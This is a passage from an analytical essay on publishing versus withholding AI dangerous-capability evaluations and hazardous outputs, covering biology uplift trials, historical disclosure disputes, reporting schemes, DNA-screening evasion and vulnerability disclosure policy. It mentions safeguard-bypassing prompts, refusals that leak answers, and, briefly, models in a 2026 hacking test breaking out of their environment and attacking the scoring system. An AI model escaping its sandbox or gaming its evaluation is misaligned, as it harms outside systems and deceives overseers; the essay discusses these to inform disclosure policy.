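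Results on computer-based work look very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets for which the researchers had expert scores. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* puts accuracy at roughly 5% without AI and 17% with it, so novices with AI still got most answers wrong. The models often did better alone than when novices used them.

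Test scores are therefore a poor guide to what a novice can achieve in a laboratory. METR notes that, before the laboratory trial began, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Despite that score, o3 could not turn a beginner into a virologist in 2025.

LLMs may soon help novices in the lab more than they did in the trial. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the trial's chat transcripts and notebooks with colleagues from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the think tank RAND. In one task, 60 people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials, and the trial's records counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Only 12 succeeded at the task, which suggested that the rest lacked practical skill. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that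 could have worked, so up to 41% of those with a workable plan succeeded. Much of the trouble was bad advice from the models, and models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), also from SecureBio, argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience was never much of a barrier.

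Trials of novices also leave out people in the middle of the Goldilocks zone. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies and reports that GPT-4 gave at most mild uplift in an early OpenAI trial with 50 experts and 50 students. Anthropic later reported that PhD-level biologists planning a hypothetical biological catastrophe scored 0.64 with its Mythos Preview model and 0.37 with only the internet, though none of the plans was fully workable. No published trial seems to have tested experienced scientists with and without AI in a physical laboratory.

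A developer that claims a passage would help attackers should compare the passage with everything they can already get, including answers from models now in circulation. The developer Reflection used a similar baseline in November 2026, when it compared novices using its new model Beam with novices using Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, instead of with novices who had no AI. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the trial as a way of estimating the marginal risk of releasing Beam, meaning the risk added to what is already available. The trial was too small to be statistically significant and involved no laboratory work.

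### Three past predictions of harm

In March 1979 the US government asked a court to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from publishing an article by the activist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had put it together from public sources. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which treats weapons design information as secret even if a private citizen works it out independently. *The United States vs. The Progressive* includes excerpts from sworn statements by physicists who disagreed about how sensitive the article was.

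District Judge Robert Warren sided with the government on 28 March. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Warren (1979) doubted that anyone could build a bomb from the article alone, since that takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country move faster by letting it avoid some approaches that don't work. Comparing the two mistakes he could make, he wrote that wrongly stopping the magazine would infringe cherished rights, while wrongly letting it publish "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", as quoted in Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"*.

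The injunction failed because other people could do what Morland had done. According to MPR (1979), the Minnesota public broadcaster, the magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, told an interviewer that a Milwaukee newspaper had sent a reporter into public libraries during the case. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by another amateur researcher, Charles Hansen, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. Since then, only India and North Korea have claimed a first hydrogen bomb test, and nobody has publicly traced either programme to the magazine.

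Warren had identified a plausible reader, a country with some nuclear industry but no hydrogen bomb. The argument was weaker on whether such a country would have lacked the information without publication, since a government that could run a weapons programme could presumably also have found it in a library.

In 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin produced versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual laboratory stand-in for humans. In December the US government's National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the two papers' conclusions but leave out details that would let others repeat the work. But participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay.

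The board changed its mind at the end of March, after reading revised versions. It voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publication of Fouchier's. The board thought the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse, and that knowing the mutations could help health authorities watch for dangerous strains in the wild. Fouchier had also made it clearer that his virus did not kill ferrets that caught it through the air. Officials had failed to find a practical way to give the missing details only to scientists who needed them. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

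The members had changed their minds about what a reader could do with the papers and how much defenders would gain, not about whether bird flu was dangerous. Six of them still disagreed about Fouchier's paper, so even experts could not settle the matter by reading the same manuscript more carefully.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced it would not immediately release the full version of GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing English. As Shevlane and Dafoe recount, the company feared that people would mass-produce fake news, reviews and comments. It released larger versions in stages and the complete model that November. By then two master's students at Brown University had published their own version, partly to show that a malicious group could do the same. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

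OpenAI explained at the time why it was delaying the full release of GPT-2, set out stages and then released the model, which is more than most secrecy about AI involves. The caution may seem excessive now that millions of people use far more capable models every day. The students showed that a competent group could get round the delay within months, but not that spammers would have bothered.

As far as anyone knows, the predicted harm did not occur in any of these cases, but that is weaker evidence against secrecy than it seems. If a publication raises the chance of catastrophe by one in a thousand, it will cause no catastrophe 999 times out of a thousand, and the warning will seem mistaken each time. These cases are also famous because the information came out, and we would probably not have heard about a secret that held and prevented an attack. All three cases are still useful for checking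 the reasoning behind a prediction. In *The Progressive*, the government reasoned poorly about a point it could have checked in a library.

### Harmless pieces and a dangerous whole

Officials sometimes use the mosaic argument to justify withholding information that looks harmless on its own, on the grounds that an adversary could combine many such pieces into something dangerous. The US Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in *CIA v. Sims* (1985), when it let the CIA withhold the names of researchers and institutions that had worked on a secret programme of behavioural experiments. The court reasoned that small details can help a foreign intelligence service fill in a larger picture.

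The mosaic argument is sometimes sound, and Morland is a good example of someone assembling a mosaic. But almost any fact could be part of one, so officials could use the argument to withhold everything. They can also make it without saying what the combined facts would reveal, and then nobody can show that they are wrong.

The claim that a piece of information is dangerous when combined with what is already public can be tested if whoever makes it has to describe the dangerous combination, at least to a trusted reviewer, and explain what the new piece adds. Suppose one report says that a model succeeded with one unnamed pathogen out of ten, and a second lists the ten. A third document ranking them by difficulty could let a reader guess which one it was. An expert could check that claim, and it would give the developer a reason to withhold the ranking while keeping the score public.

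The government objected to Morland's article in *The Progressive* partly because it brought together ideas that had not appeared together before. But once the pieces are public, suppressing one assembled version protects only against people who could not put them together themselves.

AI is making it easier to piece together published information, which gives developers a reason to withhold more but can also make withholding less effective. A fact that once only an expert could interpret may now be dangerous in many more hands. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the research group's findings, includes an October 2026 report that a freely downloadable model turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. But a redaction achieves less if a model can use the surrounding text to reconstruct what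 was removed. A developer could test this before publishing a redacted report by asking a capable model to fill in the gaps.

### How long a secret lasts

Keeping an AI capability secret stops protecting people once attackers can discover it for themselves. When that happens depends largely on open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run without a developer's filters or monitoring. Once an open-weight model matches a closed one, people no longer need a report to learn what a model of that ability can do.

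In hacking, open-weight models catch up with a closed model's abilities within months. On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the best closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated a gap of four to seven months that summer, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains the four-to-seven-month range. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February 2026 on short tasks and one from November 2025 on long attacks against simulated networks.

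Open-weight models lag by less on measures of general ability. The lag has averaged four months on Epoch AI's index since January 2026. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated it at around three months. These figures may understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, perhaps because developers can train on the public tests.

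AISI treats the lag as a short period in which defenders can prepare before the same abilities become available without safeguards. This is a strong reason to publish the finding that a closed model can do something dangerous. If a developer hides such a finding for six months, hospitals and banks may first learn of the ability when attackers can download a model that has it.

An elicitation technique may become more dangerous to publish as open-weight models improve. While the only capable model sits behind its developer's filters, the technique may be of little use to outsiders. It becomes more useful once an open-weight model catches up, because nobody can block that model's users or fix the copies they have downloaded. A review date based on the lag between closed and open-weight models would release the technique just as it became more useful to attackers, unless open-weight models responded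 so readily that attackers no longer needed it.

We can also infer little about biology from the lag in hacking, and AISI warns against using its tests to draw conclusions about other abilities. Secrets about physical weapons can last much longer. Scientists in the United States worked out the central idea of the hydrogen bomb in 1951, and the government did not have to defend the secret in court until Morland wrote his article 28 years later.

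## How much of an evaluation can be published safely?

Usually only a few passages in an evaluation report would help an attacker. To pass the necessity step, a developer that keeps the whole report secret has to explain why redacting only those passages, giving access to vetted readers or delaying publication would not protect people about as well.

Several organisations and researchers have worked out which parts of a report should go to whom. Each of their schemes is in effect a list of less restrictive measures, though they did not write them as legal tests.

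### Four schemes for publishing part of a report

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published *Preliminary Reporting Tiers*, which divides information from biological evaluations into three tiers. The public should get the research question, the general field, an outline of the method, the background of any human participants, the models tested, the main findings and the study's limitations. It should also see one example question with the hazardous details removed. Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and known researchers, can also receive the full threat model, the detailed methods and a detailed interpretation of the results. Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private test sets go only to those who need them to manage the risk, chiefly the model's developer.

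Many items can change tier depending on the results. A vulnerability can go to a wider audience once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period, such as 12 months. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some experts want more openness when a developer claims its model lacks a dangerous ability, because there is less to misuse and outsiders need to check the claim. When a model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish little more than the overall level of risk.

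That is sensible for hazardous details, but if developers apply it loosely, the public will learn least about the models that matter most. The Forum also wants information shared more widely only when there is high confidence that no hazard will follow, so information stays secret when there is doubt. The Tshwane Principles instead require those who withhold information to justify doing so. The tiers are therefore more useful as a list of options than as a rule for choosing between them.

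*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, based on what a reader needs to judge a test. It was published in August 2025 after consultation with 23 experts and has 28 criteria. Most have a minimum version, worth half a point, and a fuller version, worth one point. For the threat model, for example, the minimum is to state the type of attacker, the kind of weapon and the AI abilities that would help. The fuller version also requires a reason for thinking that the test measures those abilities. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a badly designed test can earn full marks if the developer describes its design clearly.

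Under STREAM, a developer can leave out a sensitive detail without losing marks if it gives the detail to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and says so in the report. The body must also supply an attestation, which is a statement about what it saw. This gives developers an alternative to simply omitting the detail, but its value depends on what the body was asked. Readers learn much more from a statement that the testers made a serious effort to bring out the model's full ability than from a statement that the body received a file.

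The third scheme is the guidance from Canada's innovation department, ISED, mentioned earlier. The Canadian AI Safety Institute wrote it for a series by government institutes around their 2026 meeting in Seoul, as described in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Under the guidance, evaluators should be as transparent as possible by default, with exceptions for hazardous datasets, lessons from adversarial testing (attempts to make a model misbehave) and questions that might leak into training data. Instead of publishing a hazardous dataset, they should explain how they built and checked it, describe its contents in general terms and perhaps supply synthetic examples. They should also decide separately what to tell the public, trusted bodies and the model's developer.

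The Canadian rule on adversarial testing is much broader than the rest. Under it, evaluators should withhold every feature of the metrics, protocol and questions that "could assist" people in misusing a model. Almost any detail could do that, and Justice Brennan objected to the word "could" in the Pentagon Papers case for the same reason. But the guidance also calls for a careful analysis of what readers could infer, and a developer that relies on this exception should be able to produce that analysis.

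*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) proposes a "disclosure ladder". At level L0, everything is public except what the law forbids. At L1, researchers publish with redactions and record their reasons. At L2, they share the sensitive material with vetted outsiders, who can try to repeat the result or find flaws in it. At L3, they announce that the material exists and why they are holding it back, then release it once the risk has fallen. A developer can combine these levels by redacting a passage today, showing it to vetted readers tomorrow and publishing it next year, so L3 isn't really a step above L2.

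Navaie would also require a written justification for every restriction. It must state who could misuse the material and how, how likely and serious the harm is, whether redaction or controlled access would be enough, which level of the ladder applies, and when somebody will reconsider the restriction. If any part is missing, the review committee should refuse the restriction. This is close to a written version of the necessity step. The ladder is still a proposal, and Navaie designed it for alignment research in general, not for biological testing.

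### An invented report, item by item

Suppose a developer has tested a fictional model, Heron 2, on 120 private questions about why virology experiments fail. The developer is worried about a small group with undergraduate training that wants to make a known virus. Before testing, the developer decided that a score of 60% would trigger stronger safeguards. Thirty virologists averaged 40%. With web search and no safety filters, Heron 2 averaged 54% over ten runs (95% confidence interval 45% to 63%). The staff also wrote prompts that stopped the model from refusing, and kept all 1,200 transcripts.

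| Item | What publication adds for an attacker | Narrower measure than leaving it out | What stays withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | The name of a model to try | Name the model without describing its unfixed flaws | Each flaw, until the developer fixes it |
| Threat model | A possible plan, if spelled out in full | Give the type of attacker, their resources and the broad kind of weapon | The virus and the sequence of steps |
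| Threshold | Nothing useful | None needed | Nothing |
| Number of questions | Nothing useful | None needed | Nothing |
| Human baseline | Nothing useful | Give the experts' qualifications, time and tools | Their names |
| Score and uncertainty | A rough idea of how capable the model is | Publish the overall score without a breakdown by virus | Scores for particular viruses or steps |
| Elicitation method | Anything from common knowledge to a way past the safeguards | List the tools, attempts and hours, and have an outside body check the rest | Working prompts and training recipes |
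| Questions and answers | Possibly direct instructions | Print one redacted example and explain how experts wrote and checked the set | The other 119 questions and the redacted terms |
| Transcripts | Finished advice | Publish grades, labels and short redacted extracts | Complete answers to hazardous questions |

A real report suggests that this much openness is practical. SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. It published its access dates, the state of the filters, the number of questions in its main tests, the scores with margins of error, the comparison with human experts, the tools the model used and how often it refused. A developer that wanted to keep the whole Heron 2 report secret would have to explain why its test was so different from SecureBio's.

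Naming the model gives an attacker very little here, because the version without filters exists only inside the company. The Frontier Model Forum would leave out the name of a model that is poorly guarded and unusually good at producing harmful information, unless the model is already public and outside experts could help with the problem.

STREAM requires a public threat model, and the Forum reserves only a *fully specified* one for trusted readers, so the two schemes don't conflict. The sample text in STREAM describes a small group with no more than a science degree and about $15,000, trying to make an agent from an official list of dangerous ones. Readers can judge from this description whether the test fits the concern, and nobody could use it as a plan.

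The threshold, the number of questions, the baseline and the margin of error help readers check the developer's conclusion and give an attacker almost no help. If the developer published only the 54%, Heron 2 would look safely below 60%. The interval shows that the test has not settled whether it is, and the baseline shows that the model already beats the average virologist. ISED recommends an interval that covers how the model would do on other, similar questions. It helps to state which kind of error a margin covers. SecureBio reported that GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, plus or minus 0.3 points, on a 322-question virology test. That margin can hardly include the variation due to which questions were chosen, which would normally add several points for a test of that size.

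Even the format of the answers can change the conclusion readers draw from a test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) discusses a virology test on which OpenAI reported 59% for both its o3 model and the older o1. OpenAI had asked the models to pick a single correct answer. When SecureBio asked them to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Someone who saw only OpenAI's scores, without knowing the format, could easily conclude that o3 was no better at virology than o1. Publishing the answer format seems unlikely to help anyone make a virus.

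Test questions need more protection, but Reed and colleagues think one example would usually be enough to show readers what a test involves. None of the three developers' reports they studied included one. STREAM shows how to redact such a question with a sample that leaves the task's structure visible but blanks out the pathogen and the laboratory steps. The sample also gives the rough length of the missing text and labels the question as about average in difficulty.

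A developer can also reduce the need for secrecy when it writes the test. SecureBio's virology test covers skills that could be misused but leaves out overtly hazardous material. If Heron 2's developer could have measured the same skills with a harmless virus, it created part of the danger it now cites as its reason for secrecy. Some abilities probably can't be tested this way, and the developer should say so when that is the case.

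*BioDisclose* (2026), a benchmark of how AI models handle risky biomedical questions, sorts the models' answers by severity. It allows the human ratings and other labels to be released separately from the text, and it keeps the complete answers in the most severe category out of unrestricted release because readers may not need them to reproduce the overall findings. Heron 2's developer could divide its transcripts in the same way.

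A model's refusal can also be unsafe to publish. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a task and then supplied much of the answer. SecureBio printed one such reply but replaced the dangerous aim and the names of the correct tools with bracketed descriptions. The redacted passage still shows how the refusal failed, so printing the original would have added risk without helping most readers understand the failure any better.

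A published evaluation should also say what has been withheld. In Navaie's scheme, a public log records what kind of material the researchers withheld, the level of restriction, when somebody will review it and who signed the decision. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, add a useful requirement for outside evaluators working inside a company. The developer gets a narrow right to redact sensitive information but cannot remove a finding for being unfavourable, and the evaluator tells readers whether the missing material affects the conclusions. SecureBio has adopted much the same rule for its own reports. For Heron 2, an evaluator might write, without weakening the developer's security, that the withheld prompts raised the score by a few points but did not change the conclusion.

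### When test questions might leak

Another reason for secrecy is that future models might train on published questions. This can justify withholding Heron 2's 120 questions but not its score of 54%. It also gives some reason to withhold results for individual questions. SecureBio publishes only summary scores because a detailed breakdown could help developers train models for particular tasks.

Hiding the questions also protects a test less than one might expect. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five ways in which a model can benefit from information that it should not have:

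- **Direct:** the questions themselves are in its training data.
- **Derivative:** the training data contain the documents from which somebody wrote the questions.
- **Temporal:** the developer trained the model after the answer became known, so a question meant to test prediction only tests memory.
- **Distributional:** the model has seen so many similar questions that it can follow the pattern without the reasoning.
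- **Acquired:** the model finds the answer during the test, perhaps on the web or in a file that somebody left behind.

A private test set prevents only direct leakage. If Heron 2's questions came from published papers, the model may have been trained on them, and with web search it could look some of them up again. Angulo and colleagues therefore want developers to report what they did about leakage alongside each score, and to write "unknown" where they don't know. Keeping the questions off the internet also failed to protect a hacking test in July 2026, when the models taking it broke out of their test environment and into another company's systems. OpenAI, which ran the test, first reported that the models had reached the answers, while outside investigators concluded that the models were attacking the scoring system.

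The risk of questions leaking into training data is also a weak reason for refusing to show them to a government institute that trains no models. SecureBio does not give AI companies the answers to the private tests it runs for them, but a developer that writes its own test already has the questions and could train on them. The developer needs to keep its testing and training teams apart, and withholding the questions from the public does not ensure that it will.

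A developer can also take milder measures, such as publishing one question or a small part of the set and adding a canary string. This distinctive piece of text helps people detect whether a model has trained on the document.

This reason for secrecy no longer applies once the developer retires the test. It might do so because Heron 2's successors all score close to 100%, so the test no longer distinguishes between them. The developer should then publish the questions, except those that are hazardous in themselves. It may object that the new test follows the same pattern, so releasing the old questions would still help models cheat. That could justify a delay, but the developer could check this by changing details that should not affect the reasoning, as Angulo and colleagues suggest, and seeing whether scores fall. It should not be able to keep a retired test secret forever just by writing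 a similar one.

### What a redacted report still gives away

A careful reader can learn from what a report omits. Suppose Heron 2's developer has always named the branch of biology in its reports and leaves it out for the first time this year. Attackers may guess that the model did alarmingly well in that field. The Frontier Model Forum's tiers create this problem because they allow researchers to withhold more when the results are worrying. A fixed rule would reveal less, since if the developer never publishes scores for individual viruses, readers can't infer anything about this year's model from their absence.

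Fixed rules hide harmless results as well as dangerous ones, and they can't cover surprises. But the gap left by a redaction is often a weak clue. If a developer removes the name of a virus, an attacker learns that some virus caused concern, and governments already publish lists of the pathogens that worry them most. Nobody seems to have measured how much readers can recover from redacted evaluation reports.

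A score just below a threshold may be particularly useful to attackers choosing a model, because it could point them to one that is capable but lightly guarded. Heron 2, for example, outscores the average virologist, yet the developer has not added the safeguards that a score of 60% would have triggered.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) compares how well AI systems resist attempts to get round their safeguards, so its results could lead attackers to the weakest system. To limit this risk, MLCommons, the consortium behind the benchmark, publishes an overall grade for each system but gives results for particular hazards only as averages across all the systems. It treated each decision to publish as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm rather than the typical one. It also considered, among other things, whether attackers mainly lack information or materials. The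 compromise seems reasonable, though customers cannot tell which system is weak against which hazard.

Hiding Heron 2's overall score would be the wrong remedy. If the threshold is in the right place, a model below it offers attackers only limited help, so a score that draws them to the model does little harm. Outsiders need the score to discover if the threshold is too high. A developer that thinks a score below its threshold is too dangerous to publish has good reason to doubt the threshold, and adding safeguards would protect people better than withholding the score. Because Heron 2's interval reaches 63%, its developer should probably add safeguards anyway, as Anthropic did when it could not say whether its model had crossed CB-1. The argument is weaker for an open-weight model, whose developer can't add safeguards after release.

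Elicitation methods are the hardest part of an evaluation to publish safely. A low score may mean that a model is weak or that the testers did a poor job, and readers can't tell which without knowing what the testers tried. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which better prompting, tools and other techniques raised a model's performance to rival that of much larger models. But a complete account of what worked could let an attacker get the same performance. Many of the Frontier Model Forum's experts wanted the methods published, but there was not enough agreement to put them in the public tier, and the Forum suggested giving only broad principles and the amount of effort, such as hours spent.

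Much of the disagreement goes away once a developer separates ordinary methods from ways of defeating safeguards. Details of Heron 2's web search, time limits and number of runs are of little use to an attacker, because competent users already know that such things matter. SecureBio even named the openly available software it used to run GPT-5.5. The prompts that stopped Heron 2 from refusing are riskier to publish, because someone could copy them directly. The developer can report that its staff found a way past the refusals and how long it took, and give the prompts to an outside institute. After fixing the weakness, it can publish the prompts if they don't work on other models. SecureBio similarly reported that changes in wording could weaken GPT-5.5's refusals, but did not print the prompts.

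Some techniques would remain dangerous however long the developer waited to publish them. Suppose the staff had instead found a cheap way to train an open-weight model to give much better advice on making viruses. The exact recipe would be both the best evidence that they had tested the model properly and what an attacker most needed. No company could withdraw the copies already downloaded, and a summary that let other scientists repeat the work would probably let an attacker do so too. Keeping the recipe secret would therefore pass the necessity test, but the developer could still publish the size of the improvement and the effort involved, and let an independent institute repeat the training and report whether it worked.

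## When should hazardous model outputs be withheld?

A hazardous output is something a model produced that a person could use directly to cause harm, such as a working software exploit or the design of a toxin. The case for secrecy is stronger for these outputs than for a model's test scores, because a finished exploit saves an attacker the work of making one and a score does not.

Defenders often need the same outputs as attackers. A programmer can't repair a flaw without knowing where it is, and a company that screens DNA orders can't test its filter with only a summary of the output. Anyone with a similar model may also produce the same output, so withholding it may not keep it from attackers for long. For most outputs, then, the necessity step is about who should see the material first and how long everyone else should wait.

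### Protein designs that got past DNA screening

DNA synthesis companies screen orders by comparing them with genes known to be dangerous. AI protein-design tools can weaken this check by producing variants of a dangerous protein that have unfamiliar sequences but may still work like the original. In October 2023, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, and two colleagues tried this with a known toxin for a workshop on AI safety. They sent the sequences to four DNA synthesis companies, and virtually all the potentially harmful sequences passed the screening, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. A biosecurity official from the US National Security Council read their paper at the workshop and advised them not to distribute it.

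The full study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Science* two years later. The researchers used openly available AI software to redesign proteins of concern, then ran the variants through the screening tools that synthesis companies use. The tools missed thousands of them. The researchers then worked with the industry to write and install patches. In a second trial, the patched tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to the trade publication GlobalSpec.

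The 97% applies only to the variants that seemed most likely to keep the original protein's function. The designs were computer predictions, so it is unclear how the real proteins would behave. Some of the missed 3% may be harmless, and some variants that the researchers considered unlikely to work may be dangerous. Finding out would mean making potentially dangerous proteins, which is a good reason to accept the uncertainty.

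The researchers had delayed publication until companies had a patch, but they still had to decide what to do with the sequences and code. Their advisers disagreed, as Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* recounts. Some wanted everything published so that other scientists could reproduce the work and build on it, while others wanted restraint. The researchers compromised by publishing the paper and letting a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), control access to the sequences and code. Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign a usage agreement. The material is tiered by hazard.

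This is roughly what officials failed to set up for the bird flu papers in 2012. It also means Microsoft doesn't choose who may check its work.

Vetted access fairly clearly passes the necessity step here. Keeping the whole study secret would have left other screening companies unaware of the gap, while publishing all of it would have given readers a tested list of designs that get past screening at any company still using the old software.

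Suitability is less certain, because the design software was already open. A skilled protein designer could make new variants without asking IBBIS, but would not know which ones pass the screening. The case for secrecy is therefore strongest for the results on individual sequences, especially the 3% that the patched tools missed. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes vetting users of the design tools themselves. This could prevent more harm, but it would not affect copies that people have already downloaded.

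Vetting also takes time. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) addresses this concern about a related proposal to restrict biological data. A scientist who waits a month to check a published study loses little, but the same wait in the first weeks of an outbreak could lead to deaths. A committee that controls such data needs a much faster procedure for emergencies.

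The agreement with IBBIS allows for declassification when appropriate. Tying declassification to an event makes more sense than setting a date, because a dangerous protein does not become less dangerous with age. Sequences that the patched software catches could move to a less restricted tier once most synthesis companies have installed it. Those it misses should stay restricted until a later version catches them, with regular reviews so that nobody forgets them.

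### Private notice, repair and publication

Security researchers have a much older arrangement for software, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maintainer privately, with enough detail to reproduce it. The maintainer has a set period to write a fix before the finder publishes the details. Many finders publish at the deadline even if there is no fix, because a company that could keep a flaw secret indefinitely would have little reason to hurry.

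Deadlines for fixing software flaws seem to work reasonably well. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, had handled 2,131 flaws under its 90-day deadline by July 2025. Only 95 became public without a patch, according to the team's regularly updated FAQ (Project Zero, 2019). Some companies would no doubt have fixed their flaws without a deadline.

AI has made it riskier to wait before disclosing a flaw. Anthropic explains in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that a 90-day wait made sense when a flaw could be expected to stay private for months. Now, when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Suppose attackers have a 0.1% chance each day of discovering a particular flaw. The chance that they haven't found it after 90 days is 0.999 to the power of 90, or about 91%. If the daily chance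 rises to 1%, that falls to 40% after 90 days and 74% after 30. These rates are invented, but they show how quickly a long wait stops protecting people once rediscovery becomes common.

In response, Anthropic and Google shortened their deadlines in November 2026. The table compares Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) and the policy that Silvanovich announced for Project Zero in *Policy and Disclosure* (2026).

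| | Deadline for publication | After a patch | If attackers are already using the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90 days; for reports made from 1 January 2027, 30 days for high and critical severity and 45 for the rest | Waits 45 days before giving full technical details, falling to 30 | Aims for 7 days, with up to 7 more on request |
| OpenAI | None; usually publishes only with the maintainer's consent | No set wait | May publish without consent |
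| Google Project Zero | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | No separate wait | Follows another Google policy |

Google's new policy replaces Project Zero's 90+30 policy, under which a flaw that a company patched on day 47 became public on day 77, and one patched on day 83 became public on day 113. Both would now become public on day 90. Under the 30-day rule planned for 2028, both would become public on day 30, before either was patched. Google is counting on companies to patch faster, and it is phasing in the change because companies warned that an immediate switch would expose users to unfixed flaws.

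OpenAI's policy gives maintainers the most time, but it is the hardest to justify as a limited restriction. OpenAI can publish if a maintainer does not respond or act diligently, but the policy sets no deadline for that decision. Without one, a critic can't show that OpenAI has kept a flaw secret for too long.

### The PHP flaws

OpenAI's most prominent attempt at coordinated disclosure in 2026 involved PHP, a programming language that runs over 70% of websites by some estimates. In August the security firm Calif used the model GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw. Another firm, Wiz, independently found that flaw and a second one. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes how PHP's maintainers spent two months preparing fixes while Wiz, Cloudflare and others helped get protections ready.

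The secret almost lasted until the patches were ready, according to *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026). *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers first tried to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the patches came out, and that mass attacks began shortly after the release. Either details had leaked or the attackers had worked them out. During those four days, secrecy left many website owners unaware of the flaws and didn't stop every attacker. The delay still seems justified overall, since publishing in August would have left most of the web without a fix for two months.

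OpenAI later proposed a five-stage disclosure process (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*). Maintainers first confirm the flaw and test a fix. Selected organisations that protect many users learn of the flaw next, followed by governments, then a wider group of distributors and operators, and finally the public when the patch is out. To decide who hears early, responders would ask whether an organisation protects others, how long it needs and whether it can keep a secret. They would apply the same criteria to comparable organisations, which would avoid the inconsistency that led the court to strike down the order against Bank Mellat.

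Vetted access is harder to justify when only members of a programme hear about a flaw. Anthropic at first required partners in Project Glasswing, which uses the Mythos model to find flaws, to keep their findings inside the programme. In May 2026 it let them share findings with regulators, maintainers and the public if they followed responsible-disclosure standards (Quartz, 2026). The original rule probably failed the necessity step, because ordinary disclosure rules would have protected the details about as well. Under the original rule, a hospital outside Glasswing could have been running software that a partner knew to be unsafe.

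Partial release has become riskier too. Since July 2025, Project Zero has announced flaws within about a week of reporting them, naming the company, the product and the deadline but giving no technical details. Willis (2025) called this "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". But Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found an exploit for a flaw before the patch was public, though he knew only roughly what the flaw was.

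The two claims are compatible if "roughly" means something more specific than a product's name. Project Zero's list for autumn 2026 includes dozens of flaws in Apple's image software, and a competent attacker would already have thought to look there. An announcement that named the faulty function would be much closer to instructions for an attack. How much a partial release gives away now depends on what a capable model can do with it. Whoever finds a flaw could test this before the release, as they could with a redacted report.

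### Proving what a developer knew

A developer that withholds an output can still prove later that it had it. Anthropic does this for software flaws with hash commitments. A hash function is a procedure that turns any document into a short string of characters, so that the same document always gives the same string and even a tiny change gives a completely different one. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains the process:

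1. Anthropic writes the details of a flaw into a document with a fixed format. They include the project, the location of the flaw, a description and the steps to reproduce it.
2. It runs the document through a standard function called SHA-3-512, which produces a string of 512 bits.
3. It publishes the string in a public ledger, with a date and nothing else. The severity follows once the maintainer has received the report.
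4. When the disclosure period ends, it publishes the document. Anyone can run the same function on it and check that the result matches the string in the ledger.

Anthropic publishes the hash *h* = *H*(*m*) now and the document *m* later. Nobody knows a practical way to recover *m* from *h*, so the hash gives attackers nothing to use. Nobody knows a practical way to write a different document with the same hash either, so Anthropic can't revise its account afterwards. Finding one by trial and error would take about 2⁵¹² attempts, far more than any computer could make.

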